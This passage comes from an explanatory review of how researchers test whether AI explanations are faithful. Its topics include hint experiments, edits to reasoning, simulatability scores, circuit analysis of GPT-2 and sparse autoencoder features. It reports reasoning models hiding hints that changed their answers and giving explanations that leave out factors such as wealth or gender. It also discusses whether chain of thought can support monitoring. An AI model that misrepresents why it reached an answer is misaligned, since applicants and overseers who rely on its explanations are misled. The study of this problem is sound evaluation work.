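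Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). By Young's account, they put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, it was mentioned in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

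Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, as follows:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Count the hint as influential if the answer changes to that option.
4. In those cases only, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

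$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

The rate was 7,161 out of 10,276, or 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relationship to model size. Young scored the same texts in two ways (the table omits the sixth kind of hint, a reordering of the options, which rarely changed an answer):

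| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

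The keyword method accepted any text with a phrase such as "the professor said" and sent only the remaining texts to a panel of three models. Claude Sonnet 4 applied a stricter test, judging whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A text that notes the professor's opinion and then builds a seemingly independent case for the same option could pass the first test and fail the second. The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B was first of the twelve by the keyword method, at 98.9%, and seventh by Claude's judgments, at 68.3%.

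DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, against 39% the year before. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and changes to the model may explain the difference. Such a rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, and shouldn't be quoted as a property of the model alone.

Some of the "influenced" answers may also have changed by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that a language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so single runs are weak evidence about faithfulness. Young used settings that minimise randomness, but any added sentence might change an answer when two options were nearly tied. Suppose that 3% of answers moved to the hinted option for reasons unrelated to the hint. That would be about 179 of the 5,976 runs for each kind of hint, more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the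 first row. In those cases, reasoning that didn't credit the hint would be accurate. But removing all of them would raise the rate in that row only from 35.5% to 49%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole result.

People affected by a decision may see only the model's final answer, not its chain of thought. Young searched both for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, which seems too strong, since the prompt asked the model to select one option and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Still, a lender that passed on only the final answer would leave out most of the disclosures.

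### Editing the reasoning

The hint test examines what the text contains. It doesn't show whether the model needed the text at all. Lanham and colleagues addressed this in 2023, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by tampering with the reasoning before the model answered. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, describe four kinds of edit:

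| Edit | What the tester does | Result that counts against the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short and asks for an answer | The answer stays the same |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts an error and lets the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | The answer stays the same |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning and lets the model continue | The answer changes |

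Suppose a model refuses a loan after writing that the applicant earns $3,000 a month and repays $1,400, which is 47% of their income and above a limit of 40%. A tester changes the $1,400 in this explanation to $400, or 13%. If the model still refuses, the refusal evidently didn't depend on this calculation. The tester can also paraphrase the original explanation. If the model then approves the loan, its answer depended on something in the wording other than its meaning.

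According to Young, Lanham and colleagues found that the influence of the reasoning varied substantially between tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that, in the family of models they tested, one with 13 billion parameters relied on its reasoning more than others ranging from 810 million to 175 billion. One problem with the metric is that a large model may be able to answer an easy question without writing anything. Editing its reasoning then changes nothing, and the reasoning is scored as unfaithful. But unnecessary reasoning can still be accurate, just as someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 can write out a correct derivation.

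A changed answer is also limited evidence. It shows that the text influenced the model, but other things that the text doesn't mention may have influenced it too. A half-finished argument or a row of dots is also unlike the text a model normally continues from, so the answer may have changed because the input was strange, as in the removal tests for attributions.

### Comparing what matters with what the text mentions

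Matton and colleagues turned the swap in the nursing example into a general test. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The *causal effect* of a concept $C$ is the average shift in the distribution of answers $Y$ over its alternative values $c'$:

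$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'})\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\big), \qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

In the nursing example, the probability of choosing the 54-year-old rose from 0.26 to 0.70. The shift is 0.70 log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.74), or 0.42 with natural logarithms. Zero would mean no change. The *explanation-implied effect*, EE, is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason. For gender, it was zero. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question.

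In another question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to pick who is "generally incompetent", and "undetermined" is one of the options.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: CE | GPT-3.5: EE | GPT-4o: CE | GPT-4o: EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
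| The event they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| How wealthy they were | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answers, and never their wealth, which affected them a lot. The plain correlation between its effects and mention rates is −0.50. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 (90% interval −0.92 to 0.28) because their statistical model also draws on the other questions. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth either, because the top row alone is enough to produce a high correlation. Anyone checking a decision for discrimination should therefore look at each concept's effect and mention rate instead of the overall score.

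The researchers also found an omission that nobody had planted. All the models almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question, and the GPT models' explanations described it as ambiguous. Without the information about the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Safety training that discourages judgements about social groups had probably contributed to the original answers, but the explanations didn't mention the men's wealth as a reason.

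On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the data don't establish that GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was the most faithful. Results for individual questions can be clearer. When asked about a young woman who had collapsed, Claude always mentioned her vital signs in its explanations, which had an effect of 0.07 on its answers, but never her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept (0.32).

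A test that takes less work is to ask the model what would have changed its decision, such as one fewer credit inquiry, and check the validity of its answer as for any other counterfactual explanation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used such checks and found that results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models more often propose edits that change their own decisions. When a prompt guided the models with rationales, their edits became smaller and matched human-marked evidence better, but were less faithful.

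### Predicting answers to altered questions

An explanation that gives the real reason for an answer should help a reader predict what the model will do in related cases. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (*Do Models Explain Themselves?*, 2023) call this *counterfactual simulatability*. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too, and if it says they can't, the explanation was misleading.

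In their procedure, a language model writes related questions, and a judge predicts the answers from the explanation. The judge can also decide that the explanation doesn't settle a question. Let $C^*$ be the set of questions that it does settle, $h(x')$ the predicted answer to question $x'$, $o_{x'}$ the model's real answer, and $\alpha$ a measure of how similar two questions are. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = o_{x'}\big] \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \text{average of } \alpha(x', x'') \text{ over pairs in } C^*$$

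Precision here means the share of the judge's predictions that are correct. If the judge can use the explanation to predict the answers to six of ten questions and gets five right, precision is 5/6, or 0.83. Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of the questions the judge could predict, so it is higher when those questions are more varied. If three questions have pairwise similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, generality is 0.6. Both scores are necessary because an explanation that only repeats the original case could have perfect precision on near-copies of it.

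When people judged GPT-4's explanations on yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was 81.1% for chains of thought and 83.9% for post-hoc explanations, so writing the reasons first gave no clear advantage. In one example, GPT-4 said a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but then denied that pork belly was hard to find there. To check the metric, the researchers made models justify the answer they had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012).

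A precision of 80% is hard to interpret, because the judge might have predicted many of the answers without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had their judges, which were five language models, predict each answer both with and without it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{normalized simulatability gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

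If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly records of patients, employees or bank customers. The altered case was always another case from the same dataset, which avoids unrealistic combinations of features, and for the records it differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations improved accuracy, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. This is good evidence that self-explanations carry information about how models behave.

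The gain is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. They emphasise that a model's own explanations did better in all five families, and the difference seems real. But about 90% of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the one it was explaining. Different models probably treat such records in similar ways, so any sensible account of the case is a fair guide to a model's behaviour. A high gain may therefore show mainly that the model behaves typically.

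Average gains also hide bad explanations. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five judges to the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers switched the men and the women, it swerved. The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes records but only 6.0% on dilemmas like this one.

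The result may not extend far beyond structured records. An open-ended prompt offers many more possible reasons for an answer than a record with ten features. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the same kind of test to unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, with five judges ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The ordinary explanations from two Qwen models did not help the judges. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak judges but made strong ones worse, because the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used both people and models as judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive.

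Longer outputs need a different definition of a correct prediction, because nobody can guess a whole summary word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) counts a prediction as correct if the actual output is one the explanation would lead a reader to expect.

### Checking the tests on edited models

All these tests infer faithfulness from behaviour. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether this inference works by creating cases in which they knew which explanation was faithful, a method they call *Causal Diagnosticity*. They edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. For the first copy, "no, because Berlin is the capital" is a faithful explanation, and "no, because London is the capital" is unfaithful.

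A good metric should give the faithful explanation $\bar\varepsilon_i$ a higher score than the unfaithful one $\tilde\varepsilon_i$. The diagnosticity of a metric $\mathcal{F}$ is the share of pairs for which it does:

$$D(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{F}(\bar\varepsilon_i) > \mathcal{F}(\tilde\varepsilon_i)\big]$$

Random scores would give 0.50. In the main experiment, the researchers used synthetic explanations and made the edits by putting the false fact in the prompt. Each cell below gives the result for Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), then Gemma 2 (9 billion).

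| Metric | Simple facts | Analogies | Counting objects | Several-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Post-hoc explanations* | | | | |
| CC-SHAP | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| *Chains of thought* | | | | |
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
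| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

CC-SHAP uses SHAP values to compare the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation. The counterfactual edits test inserts a random adjective or adverb into the question, and marks the explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the new word.

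Counterfactual edits gives only a pass or a fail, so both explanations often get the same score, which the formula counts as a miss. Most of the zeros therefore probably mean that the metric couldn't separate the two explanations, rather than that it scored the wrong one higher. Filler tokens shows how large this effect can be. On simple facts with Qwen, it got 0.01 when the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.82 when they recorded how much its probability changed. A score that records amounts is clearly more useful, but 0.50 is not a fair baseline for a metric with so many ties. "Simulatability" here also means predicting the answer to the original question, so the low figures don't apply to the tests on altered questions.

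The metrics that record amounts have a more serious problem, which is that they can favor the unfaithful explanation. Filler tokens chose the faithful explanation for 82% of the simple facts with Qwen but only 28% with Gemma, where reversing its choices would have been more accurate. Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric. It scored significantly above 0.50 in five of its eight results, but never exceeded 0.61. No metric was significantly better than chance on multi-step reasoning. Tests on Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters showed no consistent improvement with size.

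These results depend on the edits having worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring whether the faithful explanation was more predictable to the edited model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was for simple facts, but less than half the time for analogies, where the model may have kept using what it had learned about capital cities before the edit. The analogy column, with CC-SHAP at 0.32 for one model and 0.94 for the other, is therefore hard to interpret. The column for simple facts is more trustworthy, and it alone shows that a metric that works on one model can fail on another. A lender would therefore have to validate any of these metrics on its own model before using it.

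### Leaving out a reason and giving a false one

The main dispute is about what it shows when a model's explanation doesn't mention a hint that changed its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, challenge the common practice of treating chains of thought as a way to interpret a model. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought treated it this way. If a chain of thought can leave out what changed the answer, readers who take it for the model's real reasoning will be misled.

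Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test counts explanations as unfaithful when they are only incomplete. A short text can't list everything that influenced a large network, and leaving something out doesn't make the rest untrue. The hint test measures whether the text mentions one planted feature (recall), not whether the reasons it gives are accurate (precision).

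They support this with three experiments, mainly on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The hint test classified at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful in every setting. Replacing those texts with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60% in one. The researchers could also change at least half of one model's answers by training it to forget a single step of its written reasoning. So many of the texts that failed the hint test were connected to the answer in some way.

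Another experiment measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the text. Let $p_h$ be the probability of the hinted answer, $x$ and $x_h$ the question without and with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning that the model wrote in each case. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big] \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

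Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither the hint nor the hinted reasoning, 0.30 with only the hint, and 0.45 with only the reasoning. The direct effect is 0.20 (0.30 − 0.10), and the indirect effect is 0.35 (0.45 − 0.10). With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was significantly different from zero for all three models on all three datasets, although the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

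A large indirect effect shows that the reasoning affected the answer, but it doesn't show that a reader would learn why the model answered as it did. For example, an applicant's neighbourhood could lead a model to write a one-sided account of their debts, which then leads to a refusal. The indirect effect would be large, but the applicant would not learn from the reasoning that their neighbourhood had played a part.

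The third experiment asked how often the hint turns up if the model gets several attempts. If $c$ of $n$ sampled texts mention the hint, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts does so is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor's hint, one model reached nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the other two stayed below 0.5. This score rises with $k$ for any model that mentions the hint now and then, so the rise doesn't establish Zaman and Srivastava's interpretation that the texts were incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model that mentions the hint at random in 4 of 32 texts scores 0.125 at $k = 1$ and 0.95 at $k = 16$, and an applicant normally receives only one explanation. The score stayed almost flat when the hint was in the metadata or in black squares that marked the answer, possibly because the models hardly ever mentioned those hints. The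 language model that identified mentions had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%. The findings of the first experiment held when the researchers repeated it on texts without any of the hint's words.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that when an explanation omits the hint, this doesn't prove the rest of it false. But the hint test also shows that the model chose a different option when given the same question without the hint. If the explanation presents the reasons for the hinted option as though they alone had determined the answer, it gives a wrong impression of why the answer changed, even if every sentence in it is true.

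The defence of chain of thought is stronger for tasks that require it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports experiments suggesting that the text might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad for work that requires memory or planning. If a model can't complete a task without writing down intermediate steps, a monitor can read at least some of them. Developers' own reports are cautious about this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), as quoted by Mayne and colleagues, states that the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

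The defence is weakest for the kind of decision that people most often want explained when it affects them. A model can probably score a loan application with ten features without writing anything down, so its text need not contain the real reasons.

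## Testing explanations of a model's internal computation

Written reasons can leave out whatever changed an answer, so some researchers look for explanations inside the network instead. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to work out a trained network's algorithms from its internal parts. Its explanations take two main forms. A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components that supposedly performs a particular task. A *described feature* is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute for an input), labeled with the concept it supposedly represents, such as "mentions of debt". The field also uses "feature" for inputs such as credit history.

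A tester can check both kinds of explanation by overwriting internal values while the model runs and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

### Twenty-six heads that finish a sentence

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model has 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. The paper's circuit for this task contains 26 of them. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and the last group, called name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

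They measured performance by the *logit difference*, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. The intact model averages 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name. To test whether the circuit is faithful, they did the following:

1. They ran the model on a sentence of this kind.
2. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. The average keeps the grammar but loses the information about which name is repeated.
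3. They let the circuit's heads compute from these altered inputs and recorded the logit difference.
4. They averaged over many sentences and compared the result, $F(C)$, with the intact model's $F(M)$.

The circuit scored 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's score. The test resembles the sufficiency test for rationales, but it keeps selected attention heads instead of selected words. It also left the MLP layers, the network's other main components, running as normal. When Wang and colleagues removed all the MLP layers except the first, the model could no longer do the task, so the 87% reflects what the 26 heads and the MLP layers do together.

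### Backups that a circuit can miss

When the researchers removed all the name mover heads, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads took over their role. A circuit can therefore leave out these backup heads and still appear faithful.

They therefore added a test of *completeness*, which removes the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model:

$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = \big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

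Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, and either one alone produces its full logit difference of 3.5. A circuit containing only one route is perfectly faithful. If the tester removes that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's logit difference drops to 0 while the model's stays at 3.5, so the incompleteness is 3.5.

A complete circuit has low incompleteness for every $K$, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Incompleteness was small for random subsets and for whole groups of related heads. However, a search that built up $K$ step by step to maximize incompleteness found values of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the intact model's logit difference. The circuit therefore doesn't fully capture how the model behaves when parts of the model are missing.

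*Minimality* tests for unnecessary parts. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ for which removing $v$ as well makes a difference:

$$\text{minimality}(v) = \big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

Every head reached at least 1% of the intact model's logit difference, or about 0.036. This threshold is easy to meet, particularly since the researchers could choose a favourable $K$ for each head.

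They also tested a simpler circuit without the backups or the heads that push against the correct name. Its gap from the model was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit, but tests with random subsets and groups of heads showed that it was less complete. The step-by-step search, however, found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

Some of the best evidence for the circuit came from testing a prediction about the intact model. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added a mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

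### What the 87% depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test on the same circuit with small changes to the procedure:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the signals on individual connections instead of whole heads' outputs | Higher, with a median well over 100% in one version |
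| Use activations from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Replace activations at every position, including those in the circuit's own description | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

The last change is only in whether the scores are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. The circuit's total is 4.5 out of the model's 5, or 90%. If the percentage is calculated for each sentence first, the results are 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%.

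Scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but explain many individual outputs poorly, which matters to anyone trying to understand one decision.

Miller and colleagues argue that some of these choices define the task. Replacing activations with zeros also destroys the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the components that compute it. Replacing them with averages from similar sentences preserves this information, so the circuit only needs the components that choose between names. The choice of replacement is therefore part of the question being asked, as is the choice of reference applicant for Shapley values.

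### Circuits on a common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixed many of these choices so that researchers could compare methods for finding circuits. Each test input has a partner input that supplies the replacement activations. With $m$ as the logit difference and $\varnothing$ as the model with everything replaced, faithfulness is

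$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A method must supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. The benchmark plots $f$ against size and reports two areas. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A method whose circuits all had $f = 0.9$ would have a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1. A second method whose circuits all had $f = 1.5$ would have a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5. The second method would have the better CPR, although its circuits are less like the model.

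CMD is therefore the better measure of faithfulness. On the task with two names, the best methods had a CMD of 0.03 or less on all four language models, while random circuits had about 0.7. On harder science questions, the best CMD for Llama 3.1 was 0.18. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later entries from three teams. Combining several methods raised the best CPR for GPT-2 on the names task from 2.30 to 2.43, but CMD had little room to improve there.

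These low CMDs are weak evidence about small circuits, the ones people might understand, because circuits with up to 5% of the connections cover only a twentieth of the size axis. A method could score zero at every size up to 2%, score perfectly from 5% onwards, and still get a CMD of about 0.035. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one GPT-2 circuit for the names task, with 5% of the connections, had a faithfulness of 0.07 on the kind of sentence used to find it and −0.62 on sentences with three people. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes summary scores that give small circuits more weight, along with a test called *kill*, which replaces the circuit itself to see whether the model needs it.

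Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a known circuit and scored each method on how well it ranked the circuit's connections above the others, where 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.81. Measuring each connection's exact effect one at a time scored 0.28, although the same approach had the best CMD on GPT-2's names task. They suggest that effects measured separately may not predict what happens when many connections change together. They also ran this slow method on fewer examples.

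Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of the same size is also the better one. They judged "better" mostly by how often a circuit gave the intact model's answer on new prompts. The published circuit for the names task agreed with GPT-2 on 99% of these prompts, but a published circuit for completing Python documentation agreed with its model on only 34%. Among circuits found by four automatic methods, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Choosing by faithfulness in those cases reduced agreement by only one or two percentage points on average. When the faithfulness test replaced missing activations with zeros, the worse circuit scored higher in 38% to 44% of pairs, and the average reduction reached 12 points for one method.

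Some disagreement is expected because their faithfulness score compares all the output probabilities, while the other measure uses only the answer. But the replaced activations are at least part of the cause. Geng and colleagues took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits, which reversed the ranking in 96 of them. They tried up to 50 random restorations per pair, so some reversals may be due to chance, though each also had to hold on new prompts.

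### Guessing when a feature is active

A circuit made of heads still doesn't show which concepts the model uses. Researchers often look for these with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Each entry of $h$ measures how active one feature is, and most entries are zero. A language model reads passages that activate a feature strongly and writes a description, such as "mentions of overdue payments". A judge, usually also a language model, then tests the description by using it to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

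Suppose a feature is active in 64 of 1,000 passages, and a judge using the feature's description picks 50 passages as active, 32 of them correctly. The description has a precision of 32/50, or 0.64, and a recall of 32/64, or 0.50. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found the same precision and recall for GPT-4's descriptions of individual neurons in GPT-2 XL. Those results cover only the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as best explained.

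The share of correct predictions makes the judge's performance look much better. The judge in the example is right about 950 of the 1,000 passages, or 95%, but predicting "inactive" every time would be right for 93.6%. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a common benchmark score as the judge's average precision, but the formula it gives is the share of correct predictions. This score is informative only if the test includes enough passages that activate the feature.

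### What the feature does to the output

Even a perfect prediction of when a feature is active may not reveal what the feature does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separates the two using the formulas above. A row of $W_E$ determines what activates a feature, while the matching direction in $W_D$ determines what the feature adds to the model's activations, and so which words it makes more likely. A feature that responds to overdue payments could make the model more likely to refuse, make the word "payment" more likely, or add a direction that later layers don't use.

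Correlation with the output also doesn't show that a feature affects it. Suppose two features both equal 1 when a file mentions an overdue payment and 0 otherwise, and the refusal score is twice the second feature. A regression on the first feature alone predicts that switching it off will lower the score by 2, but the score won't change. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) distinguishes the change that a fitted predictor implies from the effect of an actual edit.

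To test whether a feature influences the output, the tester has to change the feature and measure the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* did this and found no evidence that the described concepts influenced the output through the neurons it tested. *From Input to Output* (2026) scores a description against both the texts that activate the feature and the words whose probabilities change when the tester amplifies the feature in those texts.

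Mueller and colleagues test a more specific claim by copying features between runs. If certain features record whether to carry a one in addition, copying them from "30 + 47" into "17 + 25" should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. On Llama 3.1, copying features chosen from a sparse autoencoder produced the predicted answer 38% of the time on average across layers, compared with 47% for plain neurons and 54% for a method trained to find the carry.

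### SHAP scores for internal features

Attribution methods might find the features that matter with less computation. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using film reviews, GPT-2 small and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained a linear classifier to predict from the features whether a review is positive, and used SHAP to explain the classifier. They then raised the activation of each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the model's likelihood of predicting "wonderful" rather than "awful".

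| Score for each feature | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP value | 0.256 | −0.054 (not significant) |
| Classifier's weight | 0.096 (not significant) | 0.410 |

SHAP weakly indicated which features had large effects but did not indicate the direction of those effects. The first result is also fragile, since no correlation remained significant across repeated tests on random sets of 20 features. However, tests on so few features could easily miss a modest effect.

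The way the SHAP values were averaged probably explains much of the second result. For a linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the reviews being explained and in the reference reviews. Both sets were random samples from the same collection, so the sign of that difference is largely due to chance. For example, a feature with a weight of +2 that averages 0.50 in the explained reviews and 0.52 in the reference reviews gets an average SHAP value of −0.04, even though raising it makes the classifier more positive. SHAP values for single reviews avoid this problem and matched the direction of the effects better, but their correlation with the effects was still only about 0.14 among active features.

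SHAP also described the classifier exactly, whereas the effects were measured on GPT-2. The low correlations show that a faithful explanation of a classifier fitted to a model's activations can be a poor explanation of the model. They don't show that SHAP misrepresented the classifier, which may use features that GPT-2 hardly uses to choose between the two words.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP ranked the features that changed above randomly chosen ones 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, SHAP did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

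## Testing explanations with people

Most of the tests described so far compare an explanation with the model and leave out the reader. But a reader can draw a false conclusion from an accurate explanation. The refused credit applicant might see that credit history accounts for 60% of the gap and decide that applying again is pointless, although one fewer inquiry would have led to approval. To find out what people learn from an explanation, researchers have to show it to them and measure what they can do with it.

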